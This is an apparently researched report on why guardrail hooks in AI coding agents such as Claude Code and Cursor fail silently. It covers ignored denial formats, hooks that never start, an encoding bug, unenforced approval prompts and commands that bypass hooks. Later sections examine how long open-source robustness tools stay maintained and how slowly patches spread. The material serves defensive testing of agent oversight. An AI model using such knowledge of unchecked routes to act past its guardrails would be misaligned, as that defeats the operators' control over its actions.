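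The project had thorough tests for its policies and for the hook's output, but both the output format and the tests relied on the developers' assumption about what Claude Code expected. The tests therefore passed as long as the hook printed what the developers intended. No test started Claude Code, attempted a forbidden action and checked whether Claude Code blocked it. The developers corrected a different mistake in the hook's format on 2 April, in version 0.6.1, but the faulty answers remained for another two weeks.

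Patchwork's answer was wrong from the day its developers introduced the hooks in February, so the guardrail had never worked, and no change to Claude Code caused the fault. But a change of format could disable a working guardrail in the same way. Claude Code's hooks once used a field named `decision`. Anthropic now calls that format deprecated but still translates its values. If Anthropic stops translating them, and Claude Code ignores the old field as it ignored Patchwork's, hooks that rely on it will go on logging denials that have no effect.

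### Faults with other origins

Sometimes a guardrail never starts, as in a Claude Code bug report (GitHub issue 81458) described in Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?*. A project's path contained a space, and the hook configuration did not put the path in quotation marks, so the shell split the path at the space and tried to run a program that did not exist. In one session, eleven hooks missed a total of 6,865 checks this way, each time with exit code 127, and the tool calls proceeded. If all eleven hooks applied to every call, about 620 calls went unchecked.

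Mercer is a pen name used by staff at Aident, which sells tool connections for agents. The figures come second-hand from a single report, and they show how long such a fault can last but not how common it is. Users can easily overlook the fault because Claude Code still lists the guardrail among its hooks, and the script works when they run it by hand.

The default has not changed since. Users can avoid the problem with spaces by adding an `args` field, which makes Claude Code start the script without a shell, or they can set `onFailure` to "block". The `onFailure` option arrived after version 2.1.251, which Ishikawa (2026) dates to 28 August 2026 in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates*.

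In Cursor, malformed input had a similar result. On Windows, Cursor put a byte order mark, an invisible character that some programs place at the start of a text, before the JSON it sent to hooks, and standard JSON parsers reject such input. The forum report *On Windows, Cursor’s hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM* describes how a script that catches this error and returns an empty answer allows every command. The reporter first suspected that subagents were bypassing the hook, and found the cause only after logging the raw input. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and said that the example in Cursor's documentation had the same problem on Windows.

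The user who posted *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* had tested a hook by hand, and it correctly returned "deny" because the test input lacked the extra character. When Cursor ran the same hook, the agent read the protected files. The user had also turned on `failClosed`, Cursor's option for blocking an action when its hook fails. According to Cursor's staff, the script caught the parsing error and allowed the action, so `failClosed` was not triggered. After the user removed the character before parsing, the agent tried to open the folder again and reported that the guardrail had blocked it. Cursor had no date for a fix as of August 2026, so hooks for Windows still need this workaround.

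A platform change did cause Cursor to stop enforcing the "ask" answer, which is meant to pause an action until the user approves it. Cursor's staff wrote in the forum thread *Hooks* that this broke somewhere between versions 2.2 and 2.3. In *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, users reported that actions ran without a prompt even though Cursor's own log showed the answer "ask". They first saw this in version 2.3.37, from January 2026, and again in several later versions up to 2.6.11. Hooks that had worked in version 2.1 stopped pausing actions after an update, though their own code had not changed.

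By July 2026, Cursor's staff had told ragnoroct that a bug ticket was open and that Cursor respected only "deny". The thread was still active on 5 November, and Cursor has not announced a fix. Other guardrails depend on the missing feature. In May 2026, Cisco's guide to its DefenseClaw guardrail, *Block secret exfiltration from Cursor*, still described approval requests appearing inside Cursor for shell commands. Anyone who followed the guide would have expected a prompt that, according to Cursor's staff, did not work.

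GitLab's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026) explains that a command belonging to a skill, an add-on that teaches an agent a task, could run without the hook that OpenClaw calls before other tools. The advisory, published on 18 June, rates the severity as medium (4.3 out of 10). OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.5.6, but users are protected only once they install it. A guardrail's developer could not have fixed this from outside, because OpenClaw never called the guardrail for these commands.

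Claude Code has had a comparable gap. Its Monitor tool can also start shell commands, but hooks that match `Bash` have covered those commands only since version 2.1.314. Anthropic also warns that when a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook on the `Read` tool does not run. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for files that must stay private.

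### Live denial tests

None of the usual remedies covers all five of these faults:

| Fault | Live denial test | Comparing log entries | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork's answer format | Reveals it | Reveals it | No effect |
| Hook that cannot start | Reveals it | Shows calls without a check | Blocks the call |
| Cursor's input encoding | Reveals it on Windows | Shows no contradiction | Works only if the script reports the error |
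| Cursor's "ask" answer | Reveals it if the test uses "ask" | Reveals it | No effect |
| OpenClaw's skill commands | Reveals it if the test uses a skill command | Shows calls without a check | No effect |

Live denial tests work best because they check whether the action stopped. Neither Patchwork's automated tests nor the Cursor user's manual test involved the platform, so both passed even though the guardrails were useless.

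Mercer recommends trying two harmless actions in a disposable repository, one that the guardrail should allow and one that it should deny. The allowed action is needed because a broken hook that blocks everything would pass a test that only checked for a denial. The denied action should be something like a made-up test word that the guardrail recognises. Patchwork's list of checks after its fix includes `rm -rf /`, which would have been disastrous on an ordinary machine if the fix had not worked.

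The tester also has to check that the guardrail stopped the action, since the model may decline to attempt it. In the test Anthropic suggests for protected files, the script sends the model a message beginning with "Blocked:". Without that message, the test doesn't show whether the hook works.

A single test takes little effort, but thorough testing takes many. A guardrail that can return "deny" or "ask", covers Bash and PowerShell, and supports subagents as well as the main agent needs eight denial tests, and more if it runs on several operating systems. The tests also have to be frequent. Anthropic's changelog has 20 entries for the four weeks from 14 October to 10 November 2026, so testing after every update means testing on most working days. Nobody will do that by hand for long, but a script can record the platform's version number and repeat the tests when it changes. Somebody still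 has to investigate the failures. Mercer also advises repeating the tests after changes to the hook's own dependencies.

### Alerts and version checks

Patchwork's developers concluded that software should automatically flag a "denied" entry followed by "completed". This check is easy to build because Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier, so a program can match the entries. The check also runs continuously, whereas a test covers only the moment someone runs it. However, the alert arrives after the action. In Patchwork's log the gap was one second, which is too late if the action deleted a directory.

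An alert on contradictions also misses cases where the guardrail never made a decision because a hook did not start or an action bypassed it. To find these cases, a program has to look for completed actions with no earlier check, using a record from a source other than the broken guardrail.

The log format can change as well. On 21 October 2026, Anthropic added an event named `claude_code.safety_event` to the monitoring data that Claude Code can export. It recorded each tool call that a hook, permission rule or other safeguard had stopped or sent to the user for approval. The event was well suited to such an alert, but on 27 October Anthropic announced that Claude Code would no longer send it. An alert built on it that week would have stopped firing. Monitoring needs its own live test because an alert that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report.

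A guardrail can also check which version of the platform it is running on and adjust its behaviour. The adapter that pivanov documents reads Cursor's version number from the input, changes an "ask" answer to "deny" from version 2.4.21 onwards, and prints a warning. Users can no longer approve the action, but it does not run without their consent.

The check works only if its information about Cursor is correct, and pivanov's account conflicts with the forum's. The adapter's documentation dates the fault to 2.4.21 and describes Cursor as treating "ask" as a denial until version 3. Cursor's staff dated the fault to before 2.3, and users saw actions run in versions 2.3.37 and 2.4.5. On those versions, the adapter would pass "ask" through unchanged, and the action would probably run. The opposite error is also likely in future. If Cursor repairs "ask", the adapter will keep denying these actions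 until someone updates its rule or the user turns the check off. pivanov last verified the fault on version 3.2.16, and by November people were using 3.27.6.

### Failing closed and its costs

When `onFailure` is set to "block", Claude Code blocks the call if the hook cannot start, times out, prints invalid JSON or ends with an exit code other than 0 or 2. Anthropic suggests testing this with the script missing by asking Claude to run `ls`, which only lists files. The setting would have stopped all the calls in Mercer's example. Patchwork's hook ran normally and printed well-formed JSON, so the setting would not have helped there if Claude Code accepted unknown fields as valid, as it apparently did in April.

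The setting also doesn't cover every type of hook. It works for hooks that run a command or contact a web address and, since 3 November 2026, for hooks that developers build into their own applications with Anthropic's Agent SDK. It isn't available for hooks that call a tool server, so the action goes ahead if the server is disconnected.

The default failure behavior can depend on unrelated software. On Windows without Git Bash, some failed hooks block the call even when `onFailure` is not set. According to Anthropic, a PowerShell hook that relies on this default no longer blocks the call when it fails once the user installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds it. Hook authors who need a particular outcome should always set `onFailure` explicitly.

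They can also make denials more reliable by using exit code 2. *Capability Matrix*, another page of pivanov's documentation, lists it as the blocking code on all three platforms the adapter supports. In Claude Code, this code blocks the call whatever the hook prints, so it would have made Patchwork's denials work despite the wrong JSON. Mercer suggests a small wrapper script that returns exit code 2 if the guardrail or a program it needs is missing. The wrapper still needs `onFailure` in case the wrapper itself fails to start.

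Platforms have a reasonable case for failing open by default. If a hook that applies to every tool breaks and each failure blocks the action, the agent cannot run commands or edit files. *7 Common Hook Mistakes* points out that it cannot even read files to find the fault. Many hooks only format code or send notifications, and a crash in one of these is a poor reason to stop all work.

Exit codes are also unreliable signs of failure. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, so a guardrail script that ends by searching for forbidden text would return 1 for every harmless command. A platform that treated this as a failure and failed closed would block the commands that the guardrail had cleared.

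Failing closed has caused problems for some Cursor users. In one recent thread on Cursor's forum, `failClosed` blocked shell commands because Cursor could not find a shell that was installed. In another, it blocked an action because a hook's output arrived empty when several tool calls ran at once. Both faults are in the connection between the platform and the hook. With the default setting, the same commands could have run unchecked, whereas failing closed interrupted work but made the faults visible.

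The case for failing open is much weaker for a hook whose only purpose is to block dangerous actions. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user reported that Cursor allowed a command when the hook's denial was invalid JSON. This can happen when a script copies text into its answer without escaping special characters. Cursor's staff agreed that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks. Anthropic already makes some exceptions to failing open. For example, a check that a developer builds into an application with the Agent SDK blocks the user's prompt if it times out, because the check may be enforcing a policy.

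Since platforms cannot tell which hooks are guardrails, it makes sense to let each hook set whether it fails closed, as long as guardrail authors make that choice. A hook that fails closed only for shell commands still lets the agent read files and help with the repair. The right setting depends on what the agent can reach. Losing a night of work may be worse than letting a few hundred commands run unchecked if the agent is reformatting a disposable copy of a project, but not if it has the passwords to a company's live database.

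Claude Code's own permission rules can enforce some prohibitions without a hook. Anthropic recommends them for anything that must always be denied, because the conditions that decide whether a hook runs are only "best-effort". Claude Code applies these rules whatever a hook returns, and Anthropic maintains them together with the platform. The rules match tools, commands and file paths, so a policy that depends on more, such as Patchwork's risk levels, still needs a guardrail and someone to test it.

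## Twenty-eight robustness-testing tools: how long they stayed maintained

Guardrails need continued testing as their platforms change, so users need some idea of how long maintainers tend to stay. Archived libraries such as Rebuff and LLM Guard are poor evidence of this, because maintenance has ended on every archived library. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines a whole class of related software, including both active and inactive tools. The 28 tools it covers test how well machine-learning models withstand attacks and altered inputs, such as an image changed slightly until a model mislabels it. Only five of the 28 were active on 21 January 2026.

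Like guardrails, these tools depend on interfaces that other people control, in this case those of machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch. They also have to keep up with new attacks.

### Selection and the 180-day rule

The researchers started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and drew 43 search terms from their documentation and code. They searched GitHub for Python projects using these terms and found 334 more candidates. They rejected 317, including course assignments, scripts that only reproduced one paper, and projects without an open-source licence, which left 17 new tools. Obscure tools are probably missing, because the researchers sorted projects by stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and kept at most ten results per search.

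A tool counted as active if its main branch had at least one commit (a recorded change to the code) in the preceding 180 days. Of the rest, 22 were inactive and one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived.

A limit of one year instead of 180 days could have raised the number of active tools to as many as 11, because six of the inactive ones had a commit earlier in 2025. The other 16 inactive tools had gone more than a year without a commit.

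The rule can also give users some warning. Rebuff would have counted as inactive from early February 2025, about three months before Protect AI archived it.

### Estimating lifespans while some projects are still active

The researchers could not simply average the ages at which projects stopped, because five had not stopped. Leaving those five out would make lifespans look too short, and so would pretending that they ended on the day of the count. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both errors by using each active project for as long as it has been observable. It gives the probability S(t) that a project is still active at age t:

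S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product has one factor for each age, up to t, at which a project went inactive. In each factor, nᵢ is the number of projects still active and under observation just before that age, and dᵢ is the number that went inactive at that age.

In a hypothetical set of five projects, three became inactive, at one, three and four years old. The other two are still active, at two and five years old.

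| Age in years | Under observation (n) | Went inactive (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.27 |

The two-year-old project counts at age one but not at age three, since nobody knows yet whether it will last that long. The median lifespan is the age at which S(t) first drops to 0.5 or below, and here it is four years. Using only the three finished projects would give a median of three years.

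Owotogbe and colleagues applied this method to the 27 tools that were not archived. The median time to inactivity was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. They estimated that 92.44% of tools were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. The one-year figure would result if one of the 27 tools went inactive, one active tool was then too young to be followed further, and one of the remaining 25 went inactive (26/27 × 24/25 = 0.9244).

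Each finished lifespan includes a final 180 days in which nobody changed the main branch. The paper also reports a conflicting set of results, with a median of 34.7 months and survival of 85.7% after one year and 25.5% after five. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the second set probably measures lifespans only up to the last commit. If so, it is more useful to users, because that is when fixes stop.

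On either measure, a team can expect to have to replace such a tool or maintain it itself within a few years. About half of the tools are still active at 40 months. If tools stop being maintained independently of one another, a team that depends on three of them has about a one in eight chance that all three are still active at that age.

### CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

CleverHans, the most popular tool in the sample, was inactive. It is a library of attacks for testing models, started in 2016, with 108 contributors and more than 6,400 stars. The last commit on its main branch was in 2023, yet another 221 people starred it in 2025. Contributions had dropped much earlier, from 119 proposed changes in 2019 to 17 in 2020. An older guide to CleverHans discourages new tutorials because "every line of code requires ongoing testing and maintenance indefinitely".

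The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), with almost 5,800 stars, was active. IBM released it in 2018 and two years later gave it to LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, together with toolkits for detecting bias and explaining models. LF AI (2020) promised the three projects neutral, open governance. The foundation, later renamed LF AI & Data, lists the help ART received as programme management, event coordination, legal services and marketing, and does not mention paid programmers.

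Two projects are not enough to show that the foundation kept ART alive, because they differed in many ways besides hosting. For instance, ART had a company behind it, and a member of IBM's research staff led its development. ART may also have succeeded before the foundation's support made any difference. LF AI & Data promoted it to its highest level because it already had many users and steady contributions from several organisations, and projects selected for being healthy will tend to look healthy whether or not the foundation's services help them.

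The other tools don't show whether foundation hosting helps keep a tool maintained. URET, another IBM tool, stayed in IBM's own GitHub account and had its last commit in 2024, but it had only 22 commits, compared with ART's 13,057. The other four active tools came from universities and Intel, and Owotogbe and colleagues mention a foundation only for ART. To measure the effect of hosting, a researcher would need to compare many projects that joined a foundation with projects that did not join one but had been similarly active before the joining date.

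ART may also have become inactive soon after the count. Beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained* (2026), from a site that tracks AI projects, dates the last commit to 13 November 2025 and classes ART as "dying". OpenTrain, a similar site, dates the last upload of code to 12 December. Without a newer commit, ART would have become inactive under the 180-day rule on 12 May 2026 or, by OpenTrain's date, on 10 June. Neither site is a strong source, and the Linux Foundation's dashboard, LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, labels the project "Active", but it also rates ART's health as only "Fair", mainly because of slow development, and lists three active maintainers who can approve changes.

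On 12 May 2026, Red Hat (2026) recorded a serious vulnerability in ART's code for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. It affects versions up to 1.20.1, from July 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) describes another, recorded the same day, that could let an attacker run code remotely. In early July, neither entry listed a fixed version. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts about 27,700 downloads a month, including automated ones, and most of the recent downloads were of version 1.20.1.

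### What the maintainers worked on

To find out what upkeep involved, Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes) for nine terms. "Changelog" matched 530 records, "API" 320, "deprecation" 104, "refactor" 77 and "integration" 57. An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and deprecation is a notice that a feature will be removed. The researchers checked 120 matches by hand and found that 118 concerned maintenance.

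ART's maintainers, for example, had to update it because other people's software had changed. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the release dropped support for two machine-learning frameworks, MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, along with the attacks that existed only for them. It also added support for version 8 and later of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images.

Most such records closed quickly, but a few took very long. Those that mentioned an API stayed open for a median of 4.87 days and a mean of 54.41 days. The 15 closed records on backward compatibility (keeping older code working after a change) stayed open for a median of almost 33 days. These figures don't measure how many hours anyone worked on a record.

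The researchers searched for compatibility work and found plenty of it. This confirms that the routine part of upkeep is substantial even for testing tools, which, unlike guardrails, nobody runs in production on every action. But the search cannot show how maintainers divided their time between changed interfaces and new attacks, because none of the nine search terms concerned attacks.

### From test tools to guardrails

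Developers run robustness tests occasionally, and can keep an old version of the tool in an isolated environment with the old framework. A guardrail has to work with the user's current version of the platform, which may change several times a week. Six months without a commit is therefore more worrying for a guardrail than for a test library. Still, a model may look robust in an old test tool only because the tool lacks the latest attacks.

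This sample cannot show whether guardrails last longer than test tools. Universities produced at least 20 of the 28 tools, and Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that development of research software often slows once the paper is published. Developers have more reason to maintain a guardrail with paying customers, although LLM Guard had a company behind it and was still archived.

The five-year survival figure also rests on a small sample, since only six tools have commits spanning more than five years. The researchers found that active tools had more commits and contributors in the previous two years than inactive ones, but this is close to circular because they had defined activity by recent commits.

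### Why other scientific software seems to last longer

A much larger study, *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It followed 18,247 scientific projects and counted six months without a commit as abandonment. The projects had an average lifespan of 6.44 years and an 8% lower risk of abandonment than non-scientific projects of similar size and age.

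The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 6.44 years are a mean, calculated as the area under the survival curve up to age 15, and a few long-lived projects raise a mean far more than a median. The larger study also included only projects with more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. Seventeen of the 28 robustness tools have too few commits to qualify. Those 17 had a median span of about one year, compared with four for the other 11, judging by the years of their first and last commits. Part of that gap arises because projects that last longer collect more commits, but the gap still shows how strongly an entry requirement can lengthen the average.

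Code written for a particular publication lasted 3.94 years on average, while general scientific infrastructure lasted 7.44. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.74 years. Projects that more software depended on had a lower risk of abandonment, which is mildly encouraging for widely used guardrails.

In the larger study, projects that began later had a higher risk of abandonment. The Kaplan–Meier figures for the robustness tools assume that young projects will fare like older ones, so if newer robustness tools follow the same pattern, the curve overstates how long they will stay maintained.

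### Inactive projects that came back

Some inactive projects are finished, and others resume. The number counted as abandoned depends heavily on how long a project must go without a commit. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) used the same collection of scientific software and counted 18,030 projects as abandoned with a limit of one month, but 8,010 with a limit of 36 months.

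They then found that 2,984 of the 12,570 apparently abandoned projects, or about 24%, had new commits after meeting the six-month definition. In a sample of 750 of these, 27.9% recovered and kept going, while 31.6% recovered and then declined again. Another 11.5% were false revivals, with only automated commits or a single burst of at most five commits. If the sample were representative, only about 7% of all the apparently abandoned projects would have made a lasting recovery. The sample favoured popular projects, so this is a rough estimate at best.

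Any rule that counts commits, including the one for the 28 tools, can classify a project as active when only bots are still committing to it. The ecosyste.ms page *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats* attributes 207 of 372 pull requests for ART to bots.

*Beyond the Grave* also reports why projects paused. Where the researchers could identify a cause, 156 projects had reached a planned release or finished a set of features, and only 29 had completed a piece of research. This complicates the idea that research software stops when the paper appears, but every project in the sample had seemed to revive, so it leaves out those that stopped for good after publication.

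Projects that made a lasting recovery had typically paused for three months, compared with nine months for those that never really recovered. Still, 36 projects resumed lasting work after long gaps, typically of 16 months. Newcomers took over 48 projects, of which 58.3% declined again and 20.8% made a lasting recovery. A team considering a fork of an archived guardrail should therefore look for about a year of human commits, because a first release with a few overdue fixes is weak evidence that the new maintainer will stay.

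## npm packages: how users respond to abandonment and security patches

Users can replace or fork an abandoned tool only once they notice that its maintainers have left. The best evidence on how often they do comes from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, where developers get ready-made code for tasks such as reading dates or drawing charts. Mens and Decan (2024), in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software*, report that npm has almost 4.9 million packages. A project lists its dependencies, the packages it relies on, in a file named `package.json`. Public projects keep that file's history, so researchers can see when a developer updated or removed a dependency.

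In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) studied 28,100 widely used packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in at least one month between 2015 and 2020. Maintainers abandoned 4,108 of them, or 15%, during those six years. Most projects that depended on an abandoned package kept it.

### Which packages counted as abandoned

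The researchers counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had given explicit notice, by archiving the repository, adding a "no maintenance intended" badge or writing in the README that maintenance had ended. They also counted packages where work had stopped abruptly, meaning at least two years with ten or more contributor actions a year, followed by two years with none. They tried allowing a few commits a year in the quiet period, but this included too many finished packages that still received an occasional fix.

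This is much stricter than the 180-day limit for the robustness tools. The 15% is a lower bound because the second rule needs two years of data before and after the stop, so it could only detect packages that stopped in the middle two years of the six-year period. It also misses packages that declined gradually.

A looser definition of abandonment gives much higher figures. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) counts a library in Maven, the main registry for Java, as abandoned if it had no release in the last two years of the data. By that measure, more than 20% of active libraries were abandoned in each year from 2015 to 2021. The sample included obscure libraries, and the rule can't separate abandoned libraries from finished ones. Popularity doesn't seem to protect a package, though, since the abandoned packages in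 npm had about as many downloads and stars as the others.

### How projects responded

Miller and colleagues found 2,288 active projects on GitHub that directly used one of these packages when its maintenance ended. They followed the projects until September 2023 and compared them with projects that had a new version or a security patch to install.

| Event | Projects | Share that responded | Average time to respond |
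|---|---|---|---|
| Package abandoned | 2,288 | 18% removed it | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary new version | 7,916 | 17% updated | 10.5 months |
| Security patch | 3,857 | 44% updated | 8.5 months |

The averages cover only the projects that responded. The table also leaves out projects whose settings let npm install the new version automatically, which would account for 33% of ordinary updates and 70% of security patches. If 70% of projects receive a patch automatically and 44% of the rest install it by hand, about 83% eventually get it, most of them automatically. However, a project that freezes its installed versions may still receive the patch late.

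No such setting exists for abandonment, because npm cannot choose a replacement and rewrite the project's code to use it. Tools such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, made no significant difference to whether projects removed an abandoned package. These tools check for new versions, which an abandoned package doesn't have. Projects that kept their other dependencies up to date were more likely to remove abandoned packages.

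At any given time, projects were 1.58 times as likely to remove an abandoned package when its maintainers had announced the abandonment as when they had simply stopped maintaining it (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98), after adjusting for differences such as the project's age, size and activity. This is a ratio of rates, so it does not mean that 58% more projects eventually remove the package. If 18% of projects would remove a silently abandoned package within some period, the ratio implies that about 27% would do so with a notice (1 − 0.82^1.58), while most would still keep it.

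The true effect of a notice may be smaller, because the researchers measured time from different starting points. They counted from the last commit for packages abandoned without a notice, when no user could have known it was the last. For the other packages, they counted from the notice, which can come after a long period of inactivity, as LLM Guard's archive notice did. A notice is still worth posting even if the effect is half as large, because it takes a maintainer only a few minutes to write.

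### Notices that users never see

Many users never see deprecation notices. In *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 106 developers whose Python packages depended on a package that its maintainers had declared deprecated at least six months earlier. Two thirds did not know about the deprecation. More than two thirds said they rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained, and almost all the notices were on project homepages, where only people who check will find them. About 5% of the developers invited to the survey replied, so these shares are approximate.

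Of the users surveyed, 89.5% wanted to be told when a dependency was deprecated. Most also wanted the notice to suggest an alternative, but only 8.7% of notices did. In a separate survey of 118 developers of inactive packages, 39.1% knew of an alternative, but 75.4% had no plans to announce that their package was deprecated. They most often cited a lack of time, and 38.1% were unsure how to make such an announcement.

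Users' favourite form of notice was a warning during installation. This suits packages that build servers reinstall every day, but it won't reach someone who set up a guardrail a year ago and hasn't touched it since. A warning while the package is in use, another popular choice, would work better because the platform runs the guardrail throughout the agent's work. A departing maintainer could publish a last release that prints a message at the start of each session, announcing the end of maintenance and naming a replacement, although people who never install updates would still miss it.

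### When abandonment matters

Warning everyone about every abandoned package would produce too many alerts. Peruma, Choy and colleagues surveyed 75 npm developers for *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) and found that only 40% were satisfied with npm's security tools, partly because the tools raised too many alerts. For *Designing Abandabot* (2026), Miller, He and colleagues therefore asked 22 maintainers of JavaScript projects which abandoned dependencies they would want to hear about. Their proposed tool, Abandabot, would send only those warnings.

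The maintainers' answers depended on four factors: how important the dependency's function is to the project, how deeply the project's code relies on it, whether good alternatives exist, and how much outside change the dependency has to keep up with. They worried little about `left-pad`, which does one small job and depends on almost nothing, but more about a plugin for the programming language TypeScript, because the plugin has to change whenever the language does.

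Most guardrails are a serious concern by the last factor, since the platform's interface and the attacks both keep changing. The other three factors vary. A guardrail's importance depends on what else would stop a harmful action, so it is higher for the only check on an agent that holds production passwords than for one of several checks on an agent that also runs in a tight sandbox. A hook is usually easy to remove because it takes up a few lines in a settings file, whereas a library that an application calls in forty places could take weeks to replace. It is much easier to find an alternative to a list of protected file paths than to an injection detector.

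Developers may still underestimate the risk of an abandoned guardrail. Some interviewees did not mind if a testing tool was abandoned, because their product would work without it. An agent also works without its guardrail, often more smoothly. In a survey, other maintainers rated outside change as by far the least useful of the four factors for judging a dependency, but it is probably the most important one for a guardrail.

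The researchers also built a classifier that prompts a language model with a project's files and questions about the four factors. They compared its verdicts with those of 124 maintainers using macro-F1. This score gives equal weight to "matters" and "does not matter", and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The classifier scored 0.68 against the maintainers' unaided judgments and 0.84 against their judgments after they had read its reasoning. The second figure is probably too high, since people tend to agree with an answer they have just seen. The classifier takes its list of dependencies from `package.json`, so it would miss a guardrail that a user installed separately and registered only in the agent platform's settings.

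### How long fixes take to reach users

Even when a guardrail has active maintainers, their fixes protect only the people who install them. A 2018 study of npm by Decan, Mens and Constantinou, which Miller and colleagues cite, estimated that half of projects took almost 14 months to install a fix for a vulnerable dependency.

In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 1,677 cases in Maven in which a project had adopted a release that fixed a known vulnerability, and found a median adoption time of 85.6 days. The study covers a different registry and leaves out projects that never updated, so it doesn't show that developers have become five times faster. The researchers had usable adoption dates for only 3.8% of the cases in which a project was exposed to a vulnerability, and the median for all exposed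 projects is probably much longer.

Most of these projects usually got the fix through a routine update, not in response to the vulnerability. Only 7% of the proposals and discussions in a sample the researchers read mentioned it. Projects with better update routines therefore got the fix sooner. The median time was 10.4 days where developers had set Dependabot to propose every new version, compared with 110.6 days where the researchers found no sign of Dependabot. Careful teams are more likely to set this up, so the tool may not explain the whole difference, and it was in place for only 8.5% of the updates.

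Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in the Java logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021 and was soon widely known. It allowed attackers to run their own code on other people's servers. According to *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026), open-source projects that used Log4j took an average of 5.83 days to release patched versions. Some had to update again because the first Log4j fix was incomplete.

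Users of this software were much slower. The figures come from companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming numbers. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports that Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, found that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions. The share was 13% in 2024 and about the same in 2025, or roughly 40 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Download counts include automated traffic, but Contrast Security monitored running software in late 2024 and found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*

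Sonatype blames developers who choose a version once and never revisit it, as well as copies of Log4j that arrive inside other packages. The second cause also applies to guardrails. A company that buys a security gateway containing a third-party detector has to wait for the detector's maker to fix a flaw, the gateway's maker to include the fix, and then its own staff to install the new version.

### A model of patch uptake

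A simple model shows how much the speed of updating matters. If H is the time it takes half of users to install a fix, the share protected t days after its release is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/H)

With H at 14 months, only about 5% of users are protected after 30 days. With H at seven days, 95% are.

The model assumes that the same fraction of the remaining users installs the fix each day, about 9.4% when H is seven days and 0.16% when H is 14 months. Real users differ in how quickly they update, which makes the model's predictions inaccurate. The table compares these predictions with the share of projects in Hasan and colleagues' data that had updated, for three levels of Dependabot use. All of these projects eventually updated, so the observed shares are higher than they would be among all users.

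| Dependabot use | H in days | After 30 days: model | After 30 days: observed | After 90 days: model | After 90 days: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 110.6 | 17% | 28% | 43% | 47% |
| Security updates only | 73.2 | 25% | 36% | 57% | 53% |
| All new versions | 10.4 | 86% | 58% | 99.8% | 69% |

After 90 days, the model is roughly right for the two slower groups but badly wrong for the fastest. It predicts that almost everyone in that group will have updated by then, but 31% had not. Log4j downloads also departed from a constant rate. The share fell from 40% to 13% in two years and would have reached about 7% in 2025 at the same rate, but it stayed at 13%. A short H is therefore little guide to the slowest users, and a guardrail's maintainers should also track how many people still run the old version after three months.

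### Time before a fix exists

Users are also unprotected until a fix is released. In Hasan and colleagues' study, 17.9% of vulnerabilities appeared in the US government's public database before a fixed release was available. For high-severity vulnerabilities in this group, the typical wait from then until the fix was about eight weeks. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that in npm, the median time from the first release with a flaw to its fix was 59 months, though nobody may have known about the flaw for much of that time.

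If a fix takes D days to appear, nobody is protected until then. If half the remaining users then update every H days, the share protected after t days is 1 − 2^(−(t − D)/H), and the average user is unprotected for D + H/ln 2 days, or about D + 1.44H. With D at 14 and H at 7, that is about 24 days. For Patchwork's unenforced denials, D was roughly two months, and almost all of that time passed before anyone noticed the fault. If a guardrail has been abandoned, the fix never appears unless somebody else writes it.

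### When the platform updates itself and the guardrail does not

A developer using an ordinary library can at least keep a working combination of versions by updating nothing. A guardrail's user may not be able to, because the platform can update itself and become incompatible with the guardrail.

Suppose an agent platform update changes the format in which hooks must answer, and half of users receive it within a day. The guardrail's maintainers release a compatible version the same day, but their users install it at the Maven pace (H = 85.6 days). If the two updates spread independently, after a week 99% of users have the new platform and only about 6% have the new guardrail. About 94% are running the new platform with an old guardrail whose denials it ignores. After 30 days, that share is still 78%, but it would be about 5% if half of users had installed the new guardrail within a week.

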